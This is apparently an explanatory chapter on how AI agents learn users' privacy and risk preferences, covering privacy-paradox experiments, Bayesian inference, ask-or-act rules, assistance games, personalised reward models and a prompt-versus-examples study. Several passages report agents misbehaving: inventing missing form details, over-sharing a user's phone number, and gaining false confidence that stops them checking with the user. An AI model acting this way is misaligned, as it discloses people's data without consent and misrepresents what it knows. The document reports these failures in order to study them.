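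In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013), researchers gave people at a shopping mall gift cards for filling in a short survey. The cards were worth either $10, with purchases untracked, or $12, with purchases tracked. Kaspersky, a security company, reports that some shoppers received the $10 card and others the $12 card, and that the researchers then offered each group a swap. Both groups therefore had to decide whether avoiding tracking was worth $2. Someone with a settled preference would end up with the same card whichever one they received first.

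Acquisti and colleagues found instead that the value people put on privacy depended heavily on whether they were selling it or buying it. According to Cofone, people wanted on average more than five times as much money to make their information public as they would pay to keep it private. The typical ratio for other goods is about three. Among shoppers who started with neither card and chose between them, 42.2% took the $10 card when it was listed first, but only 26.7% did when it was listed second. An agent that learned from one of these choices would learn the effect of the list's order along with the shopper's preference.

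People also give data away more readily when they can avoid seeing what they are giving up. *Privacy and Information Avoidance* describes an experiment in which people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy also gave up their data for a small bonus when they could avoid seeing the consequences. The pattern did not appear in placebo tests, where people chose between two sums of money, so general carelessness is a poor explanation.

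### Inconsistency, missing information or unlike things

The usual explanation in the experimental literature is that people are inconsistent. They know what they want, but they give in because sharing benefits them immediately, while any harm comes later. Cofone argues that a sensible person who doesn't know the risks can behave in much the same way.

His example compares two pairs of payments. Someone prefers $100 now to $150 in a year, but prefers $150 in fifteen months to $100 in three months. The person can choose this way without changing what they want or losing self-control if they don't know whether the company promising the money is sound. The choices still look like temptation, since the only difference is that the first pair includes money now. If half of such companies never fail and the other half have only a 40% chance of surviving any three months, a promise of $150 in a year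 is worth about $77 on average, so it makes sense to take $100 now. When both payments are delayed, $100 in three months is worth $70 and $150 in fifteen months is worth about $76, so it makes sense to wait.

In privacy decisions, too, nobody knows how likely the harm is. To test whether temptation or lack of information was the better explanation, Cofone looked at what people would pay for. Those who fear temptation should pay to commit early, and those who lack information should pay to keep their options open. He offered 357 people a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let him publish their name and favourite drink on a website. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website. Waiting reduced the voucher by $1 for one group, and choosing at once reduced it by $1 for another.

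| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price difference (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118 people) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 (120 people) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, mainly because the share who waited rose from 21.8% to 60.8% when choosing at once became more expensive. But people in that group got an extra dollar for waiting, and many may have wanted the dollar more than the information. When waiting was free, most people didn't wait. A cleaner comparison is between those who gave up a dollar to wait (14.4%, or 17 people) and those who gave up a dollar to lock in privacy (10%, or 12 people). That difference could easily be due to chance, and Cofone notes that the numbers are low. The test would also miss people who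 give in to temptation without expecting to, because they see no reason to pay to lock in privacy. The experiment shows that uncertainty is a plausible explanation of such behaviour, but it doesn't rule out temptation.

Daniel Solove's *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), as Cofone reports it, argues that there is no conflict to explain, because a survey measures a general attitude while an experiment records a decision about one piece of information in one setting. Idris can care about privacy and still give a restaurant his number. This is a good reply when researchers compare a general concern about privacy with a single disclosure. It works less well for the gift card experiment, where the decision and the stakes stayed the same but the order of the list still changed people's choices.

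It also can't fully explain what Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) found in *Can Humans Oversee Agents to Prevent Privacy Leakage?* They asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to an email, and then compare it with an agent's draft that contained sensitive details. Afterwards, the researchers explained the privacy norms of the scenario and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each detail. By the participants' own ratings, harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the messages they wrote themselves. It rose to 38.4% when the researchers counted the agent's draft for everyone who preferred it, and to 55.0% when they also counted it for those who liked both versions. Here the choice and the later judgment concerned the same detail in the same message.

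Zhang, Guo and Li treat the choice as the revealed preference and the later rating as the informed one. Most participants gave no sign that they had noticed the sensitive details in the agent's draft, which supports the explanation that the two differ because participants lacked information when they chose. But the researchers had just told participants what the norms were, which may have pushed the ratings, and so the informed preference, towards those norms.

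### Known and unknown risks of a leak

If missing information drives these choices, people should behave differently when they know the risk. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* with 610 people in a simulated online shop. Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or let an AI system use their data to pick one worth 35 (50 coins were worth a dollar). The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would raise a later price by 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, at which sharing still left them 6 coins better off on average. Others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Comparison groups faced the same possible loss, but from a random surcharge unrelated to any leak.

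When people knew the chance, about half used the AI system, whether they faced a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only the range, 56% used it if the danger was a surcharge. Only 42% did if a leak would expose their attitudes to risk, waiting and generosity, and 34% if it would expose their gender, age and income range. So the threat to privacy put people off only when they didn't know how likely it was. (The gap between 42% and 34% was not statistically significant.)

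At the end, participants could bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. Those who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, although the label could save them at most 15. Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for transparency. But bids were about as high in the comparison groups, where people were bidding to avoid a surcharge, so the bids may reflect a general dislike of uncertain losses.

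Cofone argues that people share more than their concerns would suggest because they don't know the risk, but the main result of this experiment is that not knowing the risk made people share less. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that earlier privacy studies had mostly suggested the opposite. One possible reason for the difference is that their participants had read an explicit warning that the chance of a leak might be as high as 50%, and a restaurant's booking form gives no such warning. People may ignore a vague danger until someone describes it to them, and then find it frightening. If so, an agent that tells Idris "this restaurant may share your number" could make him more cautious than he would be if he knew the odds.

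### What past choices can teach an agent

These experiments give little support to the idea that people have a fixed price for their privacy. It is less clear which explanation should replace it, and the competing explanations lead to different advice for an agent that learns from past behaviour.

If Idris gives out his phone number because he can't resist finishing a booking form, his hurried choices are lapses, and an agent that copies them will repeat them much faster than he could. The agent should give more weight to what he says when he has time to think, and ask before it goes against his privacy settings. But if he stands by those bookings, an agent that does this will keep stopping him from doing what he wants.

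If a user lacked information when he made a choice, the agent has to separate what he wants from what he believed. Suppose a restaurant table is worth 2 to him, having his phone number passed to an advertiser does harm worth 10, and he thinks there is a 10% chance of this. The expected harm is 1, so he gives the number. The agent then reads the privacy policy and finds the chance is about 40%. That raises the expected harm to 4, so the agent should withhold the number even though he has always given it. But someone who puts the harm at 2.5 and the chance at 40% would have left the same record, and that person would want the agent to give the number. To tell the two apart, the agent needs to know what the user believed at the time. When it doesn't know, it has some reason to withhold the number, because it can often supply it later but can't take it back.

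On Solove's reading, a user's instruction to "keep my details private" does not contradict three disclosures to restaurants. The agent should store each choice along with the recipient, the kind of data and the conditions, and it should be slow to apply what it learned from restaurants to a pharmacy or an employer. An agent this cautious will have at most a handful of examples for each kind of decision, and none for many.

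If people construct their preferences as they go, the agent's own behaviour also affects what it learns. Suppose it fills in the phone number before showing Idris the form, and he presses "send" without changing anything. If it records this as approval, it will be more confident about filling in the number next time, and he will be no more likely to delete it. After a few months the record will contain dozens of approvals, nearly all produced by the agent's first guess, and they will be weaker evidence of his preference than a single booking in which the box was left empty for him to fill in or skip.

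## How an agent can learn preferences and when it should ask

Suppose Idris has booked tables at two restaurants himself, on a website that leaves the phone number field empty by default. He gave his number to one restaurant but not the other. His agent's conclusion should depend on what it expected of him beforehand and how reliably his choices reflect what he wants. Bayesian inference expresses both as probabilities and provides a rule for updating them.

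### Learning from two bookings

The agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives each type of user before it sees any choices. Suppose it considers only two types and gives each a probability of 0.5. An open user wants restaurants to have the number, and a guarded user doesn't.

It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a user of each type would make the choice it observed. With two options, the formula for Boltzmann rationality reduces to

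*P*(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*d*))

where *d* is how much more utility the user gets from sharing than from withholding, and β is the user's reliability, as before. If β*d* is 2.2 for open users and −0.85 for guarded ones, open users share 90% of the time and guarded users share 30% of the time. The formula treats that 30% as mistakes.

To update, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the likelihood of the observed choice and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

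| Step | Open | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of sharing | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| After the booking with a number | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of withholding | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After the booking without one | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An empty box is stronger evidence of a user's privacy preferences than a disclosure, because a guarded user is seven times as likely as an open one to leave the box empty, while an open user is three times as likely as a guarded one to disclose.

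The agent expects Idris to share next time with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, but the probability that he *wants* to share is 0.30. A prediction test would score the agent on how well it forecasts his choice. When the agent acts for him, it should use 0.30, because 0.48 includes the chance that he shares by mistake.

The agent can take its prior from a privacy norm. If 80% of people are happy to give restaurants their phone number, the agent could start at 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the same two bookings would then bring its estimate to 0.63. It would treat a new user like most people at first and rely less on the norm as it observed that user's own choices.

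Real agents rarely have a list of types with known likelihoods. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead prompts a language model to estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, and to revise those estimates after each answer. The paper found the estimates reasonably calibrated in an animal-guessing game but less so in medical diagnosis.

### Choosing a question

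An agent doesn't have to wait for choices. It can ask, and one way to pick a question is by expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. It is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and 0 when the agent is sure. For a question *q* with possible answers *y*,

gain(*q*) = *H*(now) − Σ *P*(*y*) *H*(after *y*)

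The agent gives Idris a 0.30 probability of being open and a 0.70 probability of being guarded, so the entropy is 0.88 bits. Suppose 80% of open users and 95% of guarded users would say yes to "Is privacy important to you?" Asking this would reduce the entropy by only 0.04 bits on average, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Now suppose 95% of open users but only 10% of guarded users would say yes to "Are you generally happy for restaurants to have your number?" Asking this instead would reduce the entropy by 0.52 bits on average.

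*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this idea to agents that use tools. When a tool call fails because the user left something out, a component called the Clarifier asks a targeted question about it. According to the paper, such components are needed because developers train language models mainly to answer questions, and much less to judge when to ask one.

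An agent can also ask open-ended questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, which they called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. After five minutes, it predicted the person's answers to new cases in one of three domains: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The 388 participants included comparison groups, some of whom wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead.

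The interviews gave better predictions of people's answers than the written paragraphs did in six of ten comparisons, and yes-or-no questions did so in every domain. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu, so a concrete case brought out something his description had missed. That is encouraging for privacy, where users can't foresee every form, but none of the three domains involved disclosing anything. Li and colleagues also warn that a little information about a person can be enough to predict much else about them. The former partner might well come up in an interview about what Nadia wants to hide.

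### Whether to ask at all

The agent still has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. Let *p* be the probability that the user would approve of a disclosure. Sharing something the user wanted withheld costs *L*, withholding something the user wanted shared costs *W*, and asking costs *c*. If the user's answer settles the matter, the expected losses are:

- (1 − *p*)*L* if the agent shares;
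- *pW* if it withholds;
- *c* if it asks.

The agent should choose the option with the smallest expected loss. With *L* = 10, *W* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, sharing is better than asking when (1 − *p*) × 10 < 0.2, which means *p* > 0.98. Withholding is better than asking when *p* < 0.2. Between these values, the agent should ask. For Idris, *p* is 0.30, so the agent should ask him, because the expected loss is 0.2 for asking, 0.3 for withholding and 7 for sharing.

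If the agent couldn't ask, it would share only when *p* was above *L*/(*L* + *W*), or about 0.91. At that threshold, sharing and withholding have the same expected loss, *LW*/(*L* + *W*), which is also about 0.91 here. Asking can't save more than this, so an agent should never ask when *c* is higher.

| Case | Withhold if *p* is below | Share if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 10, *W* = 1, *c* = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
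| Same, but a question costs 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Same, but a question costs 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 (never asks) |
| Same, but wrongly sharing costs 100 | 0.20 | 0.998 |
| Same, but wrongly withholding costs 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The last row might describe a shellfish allergy, where an omission is as bad as a leak, so the agent has to ask unless it is nearly certain whether the user would want it shared.

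The rule is also lopsided in a way that suits privacy. Starting from 0.5, a single empty box lowers *p* to 0.125, which is enough for the agent to withhold without asking. It takes four disclosures in a row to raise *p* above 0.98. But a threshold that high is only useful if the agent's probabilities are accurate near the top of the scale. If *p* is really 0.9 when the agent puts it at 0.98, each disclosure loses 1 on average instead of 0.2. (ARIEL, the system that Flemings and colleagues built, escalates on a different basis: whether the user's earlier judgments logically settle the new request.)

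### The value of an answer

Dong and colleagues use a more general version of the rule, which also covers questions whose answers leave some doubt. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected utility of the best action given the agent's current belief *b*. The value of information of a question is

VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) *V*(*b* after *y*) − *V*(*b*)

and the agent asks the question with the highest VoI(*q*) − *c*, provided this is positive.

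Information gain and value of information can differ sharply. The general question about restaurants has an information gain of 0.52 bits but no value for Idris's current booking. The agent would withhold the number without asking, and it would still withhold it after either answer. Even a yes raises *p* only to 0.80, because some guarded users also say yes, and withholding still has a lower expected loss (0.80) than sharing (about 2). The agent would do better to ask for permission to fill in this particular box. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly separates the agent's belief about the user from what the user has authorised, which only a verified act of consent or revocation can change.

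Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and a simulated online shop where customers left out details. Competing methods asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a set level of confidence. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. Unlike the competing methods, it needed no tuning, and the agent still asked more questions when a correct diagnosis was worth 10 than when correctly guessing an animal was worth 1.

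It performed poorly when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one set of tests that mixed animals and diagnoses, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best competitor. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything would have scored 0. The researchers set these penalties themselves and used the same one for every question, so the tests don't measure how much a question bothers a real person.

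*c* could be lower than it seems if the user can correct the agent's proposal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the chance that a user rejects the proposal and supplies the right answer, which makes proposing more attractive than asking first. For a disclosure, this works only if the user sees the draft before the agent sends it.

### Asking too often

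A fixed *c* understates the burden of each question as questions accumulate. Idris may not mind the first question over breakfast, but he would mind the twentieth. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research finding that the timing of interruptions affects how well people do their tasks and how long they take to recover. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent can look up a missing fact itself, which leaves the person free to help with another task, and when it does ask, it can do other work while it waits for a reply.

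Tired users also give worse answers. Suppose a user approves 10% of requests without reading them. The expected loss from asking is then *c* plus the expected loss from unread approvals of requests the user would have refused, or 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × 10. The agent should now withhold whenever *p* is below 0.6, rather than only below 0.2. At *p* = 0.5, for example, asking loses 0.7 and withholding loses 0.5. Frequent questions can therefore make an agent less safe as well as more annoying, unless it treats a quick "yes" as weaker evidence than a considered one.

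Current agents tend instead to ask too few questions, although this depends on how developers prompt them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks. In one, ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Such an agent might enter Idris's work number because the form required a number.

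In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask clarifying questions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore propose training models with two rewards. The first increases with how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The second is given for asking when the request is ambiguous and answering when it isn't.

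*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions before starting on software tasks. The model solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 (36.8%) while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Results often levelled off or fell as the model asked more questions, partly because the extra answers filled its context with irrelevant material. The user was simulated, though, and software tasks have right answers that a researcher can check. For a phone number, the right answer is whatever Idris wants, so the same training would need records of real people's decisions.

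### Assistance games

The ask-or-act rule assumes that the agent counts the user's losses as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds that assumption into a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Zhang, Li and colleagues use this framework in their proposal to replace permission settings with learned preferences.

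In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *a*ᴴ, the robot's action *a*ᴿ and the human's goal θ. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over it. Because they receive the same reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it, so designers don't have to program curiosity or deference as separate aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to keep the whole history.

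In older methods, the robot watched a person and assumed she was acting as if alone. One of the paper's examples shows how this can lead to a worse result. A woman first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. The robot, which started with no knowledge of her preferences, infers that she strongly prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

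People have good reason to act differently when an agent is learning from them, and an agent that doesn't expect this will misread them. Idris might refuse to give his phone number to a restaurant he trusts, to teach the agent to be careful. If the agent assumes he isn't teaching, it may conclude that he distrusts that restaurant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should infer from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

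A wrong model of the user can also do damage without any teaching. Suppose the agent still assumes that guarded users share 30% of the time, but they actually share 80% of the time because the forms look official. After four disclosures, the agent is 98.8% sure that Idris is open and begins to share without asking. With the correct likelihoods, it would be only 62% sure and would ask. More disclosures make the error worse. After ten, the agent is more than 99.99% sure when it should be about 76% sure. Because it no longer asks, it is unlikely to discover its mistake.

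The agent should therefore be uncertain about how goals produce choices, as well as about the goal itself. Suppose it had started with a 10% probability that Idris was a guarded user in a hurry who shares 80% of the time, and had split the rest equally between the original two types. After four disclosures, it would be 87% confident that he is open and would still ask.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger assistance games solvable and dropped the requirement that the human be rational, but the robot still needs some model of how the human behaves. The game also assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ doesn't change, which fits Idris poorly if he makes up his mind only when he sees the form.

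### Reward models and what pooling loses

An agent has no record of a new user's choices, so developers usually begin with other people's. They show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

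*P*(*a* beats *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*)))

Here *r*(*a*) is the score of output *a*, which replaces utility in the noisy-choice formula. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 80 of 100 people prefer a booking form with the phone number to one without it, the fitted score of the form with the number is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4.

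The same score could come from 100 people who all mildly prefer to include the number but answer inconsistently, or from 80 people like Marta and 20 like Idris who each answer completely consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the usual model assumes the first case, in which all annotators have the same underlying preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when that assumption is false, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who gave the answer.

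Borda count doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that learns from mostly well-off customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. The chatbot stops mentioning the grant, which helps the majority slightly but harms poorer students a great deal. If including the phone number benefits each of the 80 people by 1 and harms each of the 20 by 10, it does more harm than good overall, but the reward model will still score it higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data.

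Their partial remedy is a model that gives each output a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The visible text could explain 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two, so the model had detected the disagreement. An agent could ask when the range is wide, although it wouldn't know from the range alone which side Idris was on.

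Some of the answers may not express preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data. This flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If annotators make up their answers on the spot, pooling more answers won't necessarily help.

### A component for each user

A personalised reward model tries to keep what people share and add what is particular to each of them. Suppose a model scores booking forms on convenience, *f*₁, and exposure, *f*₂. A user's reward is

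*r* = (*w*₁ + *d*₁)*f*₁ + (*w*₂ + *d*₂)*f*₂

where the weights *w* are the same for everyone and the adjustments *d* belong to one user. Say the shared weights are 1 and −1, and that including the phone number adds 2 to convenience and 1 to exposure. Including it then raises the score by 1 for a typical user. If Idris's adjustments are 0 and −2, it lowers his score by 1. Real models learn the features as well as the weights. Given a new user, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only that user's coefficients from a set of calibration answers.

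The idea is sensible, but the most careful recent test found no benefit from adjusting for individuals. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted such a model to two large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers, PRISM and Community Alignment. The model predicted choices in Community Alignment about 3 percentage points better than a standard reward model. Setting every individual adjustment to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, learning adjustments from five choices made predictions slightly worse than treating them like everyone else.

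The same result would appear if the method couldn't detect individual tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on invented users with opposing tastes. Each user's own component predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared component. The method also recovered artificial preferences they had added to the PRISM data. They don't conclude that the real users had no individual preferences, because the method could have missed weaker or more complicated ones and many users had supplied few choices.

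The test also exposed a problem with earlier results. The published code for LoRe, a rival method, stored the answers people chose as plain text and the answers they rejected as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its brackets. After the researchers corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two answers to each of 2,830 users' questions, one that met that user's own criteria and one that avoided them. No reward model picked the right answer more than 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas. The models did not see the user's history, so this result mostly shows how well they can choose using general standards of quality. The rejected answers were also rated somewhat less helpful overall, which gave the models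 another clue. Adding the raw history lowered accuracy, but having a separate model first turn it into a list of likely criteria reversed the drop and often raised accuracy above the original score.

Other tests also suggest that reward models make poor use of information about a user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a personalised reward model examples of a user's choices, then reversed every label so that the examples described somebody with the opposite tastes. The model's scores hardly changed. The paper's solution is to update part of the model on each user's examples instead of only placing them in the prompt. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores of trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper suggests that ideally the users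 themselves should judge the answers.

All of these tests are about chatbot answers, where most people may want much the same things: accuracy, relevance and a clear explanation. Marta and Idris disagree about one concrete act, which could make their preferences easier to learn. Idris can also tell the agent "never give restaurants my number", a rule that a reward model would have to infer from many pairs of forms.

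## Choice experiments: instructing an agent in words or by example

Idris can tell his agent in writing what he wants, or he can show it his past choices. Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared the two methods in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, using choices between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible payments with known probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing. People differ in how much risk they will accept, so an agent usually needs to know something about a person to work out the right choice for them.

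### Thirteen choices and a prompt

The 267 participants, all U.S. adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy because one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average. Five were hard, and six tested for choices that break the rules of standard economic theory. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new pairs.

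Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each person, both running Claude Opus 4.5. One received the person's first 13 choices, and the other received only the prompt. They compared the two agents' match rates on the 13 new choices.

The payments gave people a reason to take both tasks seriously. On top of a fixed $5, each person received the result of one lottery, drawn at random from one of four sets of decisions. These were the person's own new choices and the choices made by the agent with the examples, the agent with the prompt, and whichever of the two agents the person had picked to act for them. A careless prompt could therefore cost its writer money. The researchers didn't tell participants that the agents would be scored against the participants' new choices, because that might have tempted them to make choices that matched their prompt.

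| What the agent or model had to go on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

Agents given examples were 3.4 percentage points more accurate, before rounding, than agents given prompts. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half a question out of 13. Most of the accuracy came from what people have in common, since an agent that knew nothing about the person already got about eight and a half questions right, and seeing all 13 choices added little more than one correct answer.

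Two past choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the six pairs that tested economic theory. Choices from the easy pairs helped less, probably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

### How high a match rate can go

A match rate of 74% should be compared with the best rate any agent could achieve, which may be below 100% because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a woman who faces one pair of lotteries many times would pick the safer one 70% of the time. The best an agent can do is always predict the safer one, which will be right 70% of the time. Using her own earlier answer as the prediction would be less accurate, since two of her answers agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

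More generally, if people repeat their answers at an average rate of *s*, the highest possible match rate lies between *s* and (1 + √(2*s* − 1))/2. With *s* = 0.8, it is 80% if people are certain about 60% of the questions and toss a coin on the rest, and 89% if they are equally unsure about every question.

Ellis and Huang don't measure this limit, because the second set of pairs contained altered versions of the first and no exact repeats. The agent with the examples would have covered three-fifths of the distance between knowing nothing and predicting as well as possible if the limit were 80%, but less than two-fifths if it were 89%.

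The agent with the examples matched 99% of choices in the easy pairs but only 69% in the hard ones. Four of the five hard pairs in the first set came from a study of people's tendency to choose differently on different occasions, which may explain many of the misses. The economic model did about as well as the agent, which suggests that the agent overlooked little that a standard method would have found. But both had only 13 choices to learn from, and more might have helped.

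The same limit would apply to a test of how well an agent predicts Idris's disclosures. If he gives his number to three of every four similar restaurants, depending on his mood, an agent that can't detect his mood will match at most 75% of those choices. He might not want an agent to reproduce his moods anyway.

### Why the prompts did worse

The prompts may have done worse because risk preferences are impossible to put into words, or because people didn't put them into words well. To find out which, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt from each person's 13 choices, following the same instructions the person had received. Agents given these prompts matched 73% of the new choices, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of agents given the choices themselves. So text can convey nearly all the useful information in the examples.

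Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239, or roughly two sentences. People were much more likely to use words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude favoured "expected" and "value". Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words, but some may not have wanted to write more. The gap between the two agents was smaller for people who described themselves as patient or comfortable with AI, which fits either explanation. The gap was also smaller when a person's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's, but this relationship accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

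Ellis and Huang then reran the analysis with GPT-5.4, using the same people's choices and prompts, and the main results were similar. Prompts written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own, at 71%, but GPT-5.4 reached 74% with prompts Claude had written. The rerun makes it less likely that the results depend on one model, but it doesn't show whether another group of people would behave the same way.

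The models differed more when a person's written prompt and examples pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, although their experiment didn't test that. With Claude, the prompt and examples conflicted in 25% of decisions. The examples led to the right choice 3.4 percentage points more often overall, which implies that they were right in about 57% of the conflicts. An agent that always followed one source would therefore often be wrong when the two conflicted.

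### Who does better with examples, and who can tell

The examples gave a better match for 46% of people and the prompts for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. These figures don't establish that different people need different methods, because luck would produce a similar spread over so few questions. If everybody were alike, with the two agents disagreeing on a quarter of questions and the examples winning 57% of the disagreements, the examples would still come out ahead for about 48% of people and the prompts for 30%, with 22% tied.

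The pairs that tested economic theory give better evidence of real differences. For example (with invented amounts), someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second comparison divides the probabilities in the first by four, so expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, implies that the preference should stay the same. Many people switch, a kind of pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous.

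Each participant could show up to four such effects. The two agents did about equally well for participants who showed none. With each additional effect, the match rate fell by 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt, but by only 2.6 points for the agent with the examples. Ellis and Huang suggest that participants who show more effects have more complicated preferences, which show up in their choices even if they can't describe them.

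People weren't good at telling which agent would suit them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that matched them better, which isn't significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Although 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, their expectations were inaccurate. People who picked the prompt thought it was the better guide when, on average, the examples were. Those who picked the examples correctly expected them to be better but greatly overestimated the difference.

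The 56% is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because which agent did better depended a lot on luck. Someone who always chose the agent instructed by example would have been right in only 62% of the cases without a tie. People's mistaken beliefs about how much better one agent was are stronger evidence that they misjudge what an agent has learned about them.

### Expecting the model to choose as people do

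He and colleagues studied a more basic misjudgement, of how an AI chooses when it knows nothing about its user. In January 2025, they asked 300 people to make nine decisions about money, covering risk, waiting, giving to others and strategic games. The participants then predicted the average choice GPT-4o had made in the same problems on behalf of "the user". They saw the exact instructions GPT-4o had received, which described the user as busy but gave no information about the user's tastes. Each prediction within 10% of the true average earned 10 cents.

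| Problem | People's own average | What they expected of the AI | What GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

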